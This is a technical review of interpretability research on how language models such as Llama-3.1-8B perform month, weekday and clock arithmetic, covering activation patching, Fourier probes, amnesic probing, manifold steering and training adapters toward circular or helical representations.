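In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues tested the rotation hypothesis in Llama-3.1-8B with plain sums and questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times. If the model added by rotating around a circle, the step from December to January should be no harder than any other. Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the starting month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but only 55% when the total was higher. Larger offsets explain part of the difference, but even with offsets of 12 or less, the model correctly answered only about two thirds of the questions that crossed the year's end.

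To locate the addition, they used distributed alignment search, as Makelov and colleagues had for names, but trained subspaces of several dimensions instead of a single direction. Patching such a subspace should change the output as if only one chosen variable had changed. For example, patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, two months after October. They searched separately for the starting point, the offset and the answer at the last token in every layer. For each task, they trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512. The table gives the percentage of patches around the MLP in layer 18 that produced the predicted output.

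| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Sums | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

The subspaces have 8 to 16 dimensions. After the MLP, the success rate for the starting month drops by about 80 points, which suggests that this MLP combines the month with the offset. The two numbers in a plain sum are harder to separate, perhaps because the model has already begun to mix them.

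Feucht and colleagues then looked for circles with the same five-component probes as in the 2024 work. They found one on the starting word across the layers, but they could not reliably find one for the answer on the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer was available for patching.

This absence is weak evidence by itself. In Mistral, the answer's circle became visible only after subtracting the contributions of the inputs, so a probe limited to the top five components could miss a small circle at layer 18. Patching between tasks is a stronger test because the prediction is a specific wrong answer.

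### Fourteen becomes February

August is the eighth month, so adding six months gives 14. On a circle of twelve months, 14 and 2 are the same point, so a model that adds by rotating does not need to distinguish them. A model that adds in base ten first computes 14, then must convert it to February.

Feucht and colleagues merged the answer subspaces for months and for sums, then copied the contents of the merged subspace from a month question into an unrelated sum. After a patch from "six months after August", the model should answer the sum with 14 (8 + 6). At layer 18, more than 60% of such patches gave either the predicted total or that total plus 100, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the patch doesn't determine the hundreds because month questions never need them.

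This result is hard to reconcile with rotation. Questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, and the patch never raised the probability of a month's name. At this point, the last token seems to contain a number rather than a month.

The reverse patch also worked. If a patch from 6 + 8 into a month question succeeds, the model answers February. For months, these patches succeeded about as often as the model correctly answers questions with the same totals. They succeeded at least 40% of the time on all three calendar and clock tasks.

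These results also make it less likely that the patches work through dormant pathways. The search optimised each subspace only within its own task, so a direction that worked by accident would be unlikely to produce the right number when patched from a month question into a different kind of prompt.

The patches also help explain the model's mistakes. For example, twenty months after October gives a total of 30, which the model fails to convert to June. For month questions that the model answers wrongly, patching into a sum gave the correct total in 63% of interventions, so in many of these cases the model adds correctly but fails to convert the total to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model does this conversion.

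### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP in layer 18 has about 14,000 neurons. Each one takes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one of them through a non-linear function, multiplies the two, and scales its own output vector by the result. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons whose output vectors lie largely within the answer subspace, using a threshold chosen by eye. They found 28 neurons for plain addition, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the neurons for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28 for plain addition.

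| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the layer's other neurons | Without the 28 neurons | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
| Sums | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of this layer's contribution to all four tasks. Without them, accuracy is still above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

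Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the total, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Periods of 5 and 10 are the most informative, because neither number divides 7, 12 or 24. If the model added on a circle of twelve months, no neuron should respond identically to totals of 3, 8 and 13. A period of 2 would fit that circle equally well. When the researchers removed only the two neurons with a period of 2, the model gave more probability to the months on either side of the right answer.

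In about 17 of the 28 neurons, each of the two weighted sums responds to a different input on the calendar and clock tasks. In one neuron with a period of 5, for example, one sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. Multiplying a function of one input by a function of the other can give products such as cos a cos b, which the formula for the cosine of a sum requires. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected a step of this kind in GPT-J but could not isolate it.

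### Steering with probes from plain addition

Feucht and colleagues also steered the model with Fourier probes trained only on sums. For a prompt with total n, they chose another total n′ and changed the activation after layer 18 so that each probe's angle became 2πn′/T. Raising or lowering the total by one should give the next or previous month. For example, "four months after March" has a total of 7, so steering the total to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

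If ŝ and ĉ are the two outputs of the probe for period T, the original point lies at a distance r = √(ŝ² + ĉ²) from the centre. The intervention aims for the point

(10 r sin(2πn′/T), 10 r cos(2πn′/T))

which is ten times as far out. Averaged over all prompts, this shifted probability to the intended answer on every task, so directions learned from sums do affect answers about months. The results for single prompts were much noisier. Steering "seven months after January" worked for most targets, but steering "three months after January" largely failed.

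The factor of 10 weakens the evidence because it produces activations far from any that the model normally computes. Feucht and colleagues think the need for this factor suggests that these layer 18 features do not fully determine what later layers do. The patches between tasks are better evidence of how the model normally works, since they copy natural activations without enlarging them.

The results for weekdays are less tidy than those for months. Patches from weekday questions into sums gave totals 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but the two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, totals from 10 to 16 stand for Saturday to Friday. Steering could not distinguish these totals from 0 to 6, because the researchers used only periods of 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays.

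### What survives of the 2024 claim

The 2024 substitutions changed the starting word's token in the earlier layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The 2026 experiments concern the last token in Llama-3.1-8B, from about layer 18 onward. The findings are compatible, and Feucht and colleagues also found a circle on the starting word.

Changing a point in the plane of the circle changes the answer in Mistral and Llama 3, so later layers do use the plane to identify the day or month that the prompt names. But they may use the points only as labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition needs waves of period 5 and 10, so some step has to convert the starting month into these waves. No linear map can do this from the circle alone, because every weighted sum of a circle's two coordinates has the same period as the circle. A non-linear step could, and Engels and colleagues found that in their models, MLPs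 on the starting word contribute to the answer before attention copies the day to the last token. Such a step could assign a number to each position on the circle, which would require the positions to be distinct but would not require December to be next to January.

The broader claim that the circle is the model's unit of computation does not hold for the addition in Llama-3.1-8B. The suggestion of a trigonometric algorithm may still be partly right, because the model does seem to add angles, though on circles whose periods suit decimal numbers instead of the calendar. In Mistral, the answer's circle at layer 25 is at least as consistent with a late conversion as with a rotation.

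The other two models may not work in the same way. With offsets of up to 12, 78 month questions cross the end of the year. Llama 3 8B got 77 of them right, according to the published errors, while Llama-3.1-8B got about two thirds right. The real difference between the models may be smaller, because the two teams worded their questions differently and Engels and colleagues considered only the scores of month names. Mistral made errors somewhat more often on questions that cross the year's end (17%) than on the rest (9%). Patching between sums and months in these models would be a better test than comparing their errors.

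### Properties that a task does not need

Well before the work on circles, researchers had found that probes could decode information a network did not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then used a probe to try to recover tense from the network's vectors for new sentences.

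For one LSTM encoder, the probe was 82.8% accurate after training on past-tense sentences alone and 82.9% after training on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. The training and test sets shared no target verbs, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them.

Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the networks started with. In a further experiment on the full training data, the same kind of encoder scored 82.5% when it started from pretrained word vectors but only 61.4% when it started from random ones. Training on the task added little information about tense and did not remove what was already there.

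In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses a property, by deleting that property from its last layer. They trained a linear classifier for the property, removed the directions the classifier used, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which had been about 94% before any deletion.

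| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after deletion | After deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries well above the baseline, but deleting the boundary information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from deletion, although six is a small sample.

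The result for phrase boundaries comes from an experiment in which BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it needed little help from the context. When the researchers hid the word, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from deleting random directions. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT might use phrase boundaries in layers before the one where they were deleted. A model can therefore use a property even when deleting it at one layer has little effect on one task.

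### The right answer in the activations of a wrong one

A model can also give a wrong answer when the right one can be recovered from its activations with a probe. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each. The prompts then ask for the first key's value, and the filler repeats the competing value to make the task harder. With 256 tokens of filler, the model answered 20% of the prompts correctly, and most of its errors were other words from the set of about 50 possible values.

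The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's last layer to identify the correct value. On held-out prompts where the model had chosen a wrong value from the set, the probe was right 74% of the time, versus about 2% for guessing. Its accuracy was 8% at a middle layer. Last-layer accuracy fell to 39% with twice as much filler, and to 12% in a harder task where the prompt assigned several values to the same key and asked for the first.

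After the last layer, the model only applies a normalisation step and scores tokens. In these cases the output weights evidently give the wrong word a higher score, even though different weights would often recover the right one. The probe was trained on labelled examples from this exact task, whereas the output weights have to work for every kind of text. The experiment is good evidence that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model had selected the correct answer and then output a different one.

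### Why unused structure arises

Some unused structure comes from the word vectors and remains in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Cancelling information that does no harm does little to reduce the training loss. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data in which a property was random noise with respect to the task, and probes could still recover that property well above chance.

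Attention can also collect information that no later step uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied models completing rhyming couplets. Linear probes on the newline after the first line could predict the word that would end the second line, and in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they clearly outperformed probes on the next token. Ma and Rui then replaced the newline's activation at every layer with one from a line that called for a different rhyme. This switched 67% of completions to the new rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but at most 7% in each of the 13 other models.

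Most of these models instead rely on the last word of the first line throughout. Ma and Rui point out that a newline token that attends strongly to that word will acquire information about the rhyme, whether or not the model later uses it there. Tokens could likewise acquire a character count that the model does not need there.

A circular arrangement of months may also help a model predict general text, for example that "December" is likely near "ski", even if it plays no part in calendar arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B already needs a way to add numbers, and text probably contains many more plain sums than questions about months. To reuse its addition neurons for calendar arithmetic, the model only has to convert the inputs to numbers and convert the sum back, whereas rotation would need separate mechanisms for cycles of 7, 12 and 24.

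The circle for the answer in layers 22 to 25 may have a simpler origin. To produce "February", the model has to move the activation towards that token's output vector. If the output vectors for the twelve months form a circle, as the input vectors do, the activations just before the model produces a month will form one too. The circle would then result from the answer rather than help compute it.

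## Steering along a curve and training a model towards one

The circle of answers in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B may be a result of the addition rather than a step in it, but moving an activation around that circle can still change the model's output. Researchers have steered activations along such curves, and trained a model to make its curve more regular, to test whether the curves predict the effects of an intervention.

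### Steering through the means

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions whose answers are weekdays, months, letters or ages. They took the last token's activation at layer 28, reduced it to 64 dimensions with PCA, and averaged the activations for each answer. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every mean. For weekdays and months, the spline is a closed loop.

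They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gives to all the possible answers, with one extra entry for all other tokens. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The first two columns of figures in the table give the correlation between distances along this output curve and distances between activations, measured either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

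| Answers | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Output deviation, curved path | Output deviation, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points along a path and ran the remaining layers. On the curved path from Tuesday to Friday, probability moves through Wednesday and then Thursday. Straight paths often make it jump between answers that are not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes get more probability than any day. The last two columns total the outputs' distances from the output curve over the 50 points. On average, this total is 2.8 times smaller for the curved path.

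The two kinds of steering also differ in how much of the activation they replace. Steering along the straight path replaces all of it, while steering along the curved path replaces only the 64 PCA dimensions and keeps the rest of the prompt's own activation. This difference cannot explain the results for weekdays and letters, because the 64 dimensions already include all the variation between prompts. The 49 weekday prompts vary in at most 48 dimensions, and the 48 letter prompts in at most 47. For months and ages, the difference could account for part of the gap.

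### What an ordered path guarantees

The correlations of 0.999 are weaker evidence of a shared geometry than they look. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order in which the curve passes through the points. Suppose that every age had its own orthogonal direction in the activations, and that the model always gave its answer a probability of 1. Then 40 would be no closer to 41 than to 90 in either the activations or the output probabilities. But a spline drawn through the ages in order would still get longer with every step in both spaces, so distances along the two curves would be almost exactly proportional. Straight-line distances would all be equal, so they could not match the distances along the curves.

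For weekdays and months, the order comes from the angles of the means on the first two principal components, so the correct order round the loop is a finding. If the days were evenly spaced round a perfect circle, and the outputs changed evenly too, the straight-line correlation would be about 0.98. The measured correlations are only 0.89 and 0.53, which suggests that the loops bend through more dimensions than a circle does, or that the means are noisy, since each averages only seven prompts.

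The orderly outputs are also partly guaranteed, because the spline from Tuesday to Friday passes through the means for Wednesday and Thursday, and the model can be expected to output "Wednesday" at Wednesday's mean. A useful control would draw the spline through the days in a shuffled order. If the outputs followed that order just as smoothly, the experiment would show that the model maps each mean to its day, but not that it depends on how the means are arranged.

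A test in the opposite direction is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a straight path and adjusted it until the model's outputs followed the output curve. They varied only the first 32 principal components and did not give the optimiser the activation curve, but the adjusted paths still bent towards it. For weekdays, the R² between the adjusted path and the activation curve was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages. Many different activations can produce the same probabilities over seven days, so the optimiser could have found a path well away from the curve. However, the target outputs include Wednesday and Thursday, which draws the path towards the mean activations for those days.

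The researchers also steered along a surface the model had to construct from its prompt. They assigned ordinary nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with a 2,048-noun random walk between neighbouring points. The mean activations for the 25 nouns formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged, while moving along the other did the reverse. The model could not have learned this arrangement from word statistics in training, because the nouns were arbitrary.

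Another experiment used a small recurrent network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the distances between an activation and the mean activations for each position, so the agreement is largely a result of the method. The predicted frames are better evidence. Steering along the curve produced frames of the car moving smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car.

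Averaging by answer gives a single loop through the overall means, which can hide the effect of a second quantity. In Llama-3.1-70B, Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday questions by the number of days to be added, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed its own circle, and the circles lay along a curved cylinder. Steering around a circle still moved the model's answer through the days in order, but the model was less certain in the groups with larger numbers.

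### Layer 28 and layer 18

The success of steering at layer 28 is compatible with the base-ten addition that *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes at layer 18. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer. Steering there changes a result that the model is about to output, and it would work however the model had computed it. They list steering intermediate quantities as future work.

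Repeating the experiment at layer 18 would test the base-ten account. The month questions have totals from 2 to 19, so an average over all prompts whose answer is March would combine prompts with totals of 3 and 15. If the account is right, a curve through the averages for each total should steer the model better at layer 18 than a loop through the averages for each month.

### Steering an estimate of a distribution

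In the experiment on lists of random integers, Sarfati and colleagues also steered Llama-3.2-1B's estimate of the distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly match the normal distribution that produced the list. They started from lists with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and tried to shift the predicted mean to 500 by moving the last-layer activation halfway towards its average for lists with a mean of 700.

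This straight step produced a much wider distribution than intended. Steering along a spline through the average activations for means from 300 to 700 moved the mean while keeping the spread close to 100. This test is stricter than checking whether the most likely answer changes, because the intervention was supposed to change the mean without changing the spread.

It is less obvious than it seems that the straight step should fail. The logits are weighted sums of the normalised last-layer activation. The logarithm of a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ is −(x − m)²/2σ² plus a constant. Averaging this for means of 300 and 700 gives

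−(x − 500)²/2σ² + constant

which is a normal distribution with the right mean and an unchanged spread. Normalisation would make it narrower, because the midpoint of two vectors of equal length is shorter than either and has to be scaled up. The widening therefore probably comes from the way the model's logits depart from those of a normal distribution, for example by flattening out at numbers far from the mean.

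A wide distribution can also be natural for this model. When Sarfati and colleagues gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched to a mean of 700, the predicted mean moved quickly, but the spread grew and took about 300 tokens to recover. The model therefore leaves the curve of constant spread when it moves from one estimate to the other without steering. Whether a steered activation counts as natural depends on which inputs the researcher used to draw the curve.

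They also tried steering with the weight vectors of their probes, and found that a direction that works for reading a quantity doesn't always work for changing it. Adding the difference between the vectors for 700 and 300 again gave outputs of the wrong shape. A smooth path through the vectors for all the means preserved the spread, but only between about 300 and 500.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends curved steering to traits that have no known scale, such as seeking power. It uses a non-linear version of PCA to steer two small models and reports better results than with straight steering. The paper infers curvature from the ratio of distances along a learned surface to straight-line distances, but it measures the first in the units of the activations and the second in the compressed coordinates of an autoencoder. If the autoencoder halved every length, a flat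 surface would give a ratio of 2, so a ratio other than 1 does not establish curvature.

### Month arithmetic without training on answers

Todd and colleagues asked whether making a model's geometry more regular would improve its answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B month questions with offsets of up to 95, giving totals from 2 to 96. The model correctly answered every question with a total of 12 or less, but only 36.3% of all questions. They then trained low-rank adapters, which are small corrections to otherwise fixed weights, on questions with totals up to 24.

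One adapter learned from the correct answers. The other learned only from a loss on the last token's activation at layer 18, with no training signal from the answers. Fourier probes with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 read the starting month and the offset from that activation. For each value v and period T, the loss penalised the squared distance between the mean probe output and a target on a circle at the angle 2πv/T. A second term controlled the scatter within each value. In the best version, the circles were 1.45 times as large as the original spread of the means, and the target for the scatter was 1.25 times its original value. The points for different values therefore became easier to tell apart, even though each group grew.

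| Training target | Accuracy on all totals |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% |
| Correct answers | 71.9% |
| Regular circles | 73.3% |
| The model's own means, moved further apart | 61.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| The month number and offset, by regression | 45.9% |
| Regular circles in random planes | 28.4% |
| Regular circles with the values shuffled | 10.2% |

The first two adapters are best described as equally accurate overall. Todd and colleagues reported the best of many settings for each, and the accuracy of the circle-trained adapter varied by about 4 points between runs. When they chose the settings using only totals from 25 to 36, both adapters reached 62.8%. The best answer-trained adapter was more accurate within the training range (100% versus 96.8%), while the best circle-trained adapter was more accurate on totals from 49 to 96 (67.9% versus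 58.6%).

The controls show that the choice of planes and the positions of the values matter. Circles also did 13 points better than a line, which is some evidence that their shape helps. But supervising only the period of 2 raised accuracy to 63.0%. Knowing whether the month and the offset are odd or even is far from enough to find the answer, so training must have improved other information too.

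### Patching the improved planes

Todd and colleagues confirmed this with a patching experiment. Copying the coordinates in the supervised planes from either trained model into the original raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than copying the coordinates in random planes did.

They then found the 16 directions in which the trained and original activations differed most. Copying those raised accuracy to 68.9% for the circle-trained model and 65.5% for the answer-trained one. To test what these directions contain, they replaced each prompt's coordinates with the average over all prompts with the same total. This still gave 60.5% and 62.9%, whereas averaging over prompts with the same offset gave only 22.2% and 38.5%. The improvement therefore comes mainly from a clearer representation of the total, which was not part of the loss.

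The failed patch may have come too late to be a fair test. The supervised planes contain the month and the offset, but the MLP in layer 18 adds these to get a total. The averages by total worked, which suggests that the patched activations already contained the total. Correcting the month and offset after the addition would not correct the total. Patching the same planes just before that MLP would show whether the MLP uses them to compute the total.

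Patching a subspace changes only the chosen coordinates, while training on it changes earlier weights and so affects everything those weights help to compute. The rise to 73.3% is good evidence that decimal circles for the inputs are associated with accurate addition, but it does not show that later layers get the answer from the probes' planes.

### A more regular helix for line breaks

For line breaks, Todd and colleagues used three probes at layer 5, one for the character count and two for its sine and cosine with a period of 155. They trained an adapter on lines of up to 150 characters to bring the mean outputs of these probes onto a regular helix, and tested it on widths up to 300. The error is again the distance from the first predicted newline to the target width.

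| Training target | Mean error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Next token | 4.6 |
| Regular helix, read by probes | 7.3 |
| The count itself, by regression | 7.9 |
| Circle without the count direction | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The model's own means, read by probes | 9.0 |
| The model's own means, in three principal components | 9.6 |
| Regular helix in a random subspace | 10.6 |
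| Regular helix in three principal components | 13.2 |

The shape of the target mattered less here than it did with months. Training on the plain count was only 0.6 characters worse than training on the helix, and a helix in a random subspace gave almost half the improvement. The helix-trained model also lost about 3 points on two general tests of knowledge and mathematics, while ordinary fine-tuning had little effect on either.

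A closer match to the helix did not guarantee better line breaks. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the lowest error but barely changed how well a regular helix fit the model's probe outputs. The helix explained 69% of the variance in those outputs for the original model, 73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 93% after training on the helix.

The probes' subspace also differs from the one found by PCA. Ablating the top three principal components of the count means raised the error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Ablating the three probe directions had little effect within the training range, but the damage grew on longer lines. The probes were trained to predict the count, which they can do from directions where it is easy to read, while copies of the same information remain elsewhere. The helix patch that failed to improve the original model, lowering the error only to 12.9, used the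 probes' three directions, so its failure is little evidence about the principal components.

Even so, no small subspace at layer 5 seems to contain the whole improvement. Copying the 64 directions in which the helix-trained and original activations differed most left the error at 13.6, and copying 1,024 lowered it to 9.3. At layers 14 to 20, 64 directions were enough to reach about 9.3. The change is apparently spread across many directions at first and concentrated in fewer at later layers. The probed subspace is at most one part of the mechanism for line breaks, as it is for months.

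Todd and colleagues fitted a period of 155 characters to counts from 1 to 150, much as T-Tech had done. If the model had learned an oscillation with that period, the activations on the longer lines should make another turn between 150 and 300. They do not in the three supervised dimensions, and the helix's share of the variance falls from 69% to 18% in the original model. This supports the suspicion that the period reflects the range of counts the researchers sampled.

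### When a curve becomes useful during training

Experiments on a finished model cannot show whether a curve formed before, after or together with the ability that depends on it. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, followed a small transformer as it learned to break synthetic text at a fixed width. The curve for the character count emerged during an abrupt change in training, when the model also began to predict line breaks accurately.

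Ablating the count subspace had no effect early in training. As the curve approached its final shape, the same ablation increasingly raised the loss and made the model less likely to predict a newline. This agrees with the ablation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which harmed mainly newline predictions, and also shows that the model comes to depend on the subspace as the curve develops. The early result is partly unavoidable, since an ablation cannot damage an ability the model does not yet have. As in Haiku, removing the whole subspace cannot show whether the curvature itself matters.

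Chaudhari interprets the abrupt change as an escape from a saddle, a region where the loss is almost flat but slopes downwards in a few directions. During the change, the attention weights moved along only a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards along one of them. Smaller initial weights delayed the change.

*Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that in the open model OLMo-2-7B, numbers and months acquire their geometry well before the model learns to go from one to the next. For part of training, a probe or a PCA plot would therefore find an orderly curve even though the model could not yet go from one number or month to the next.
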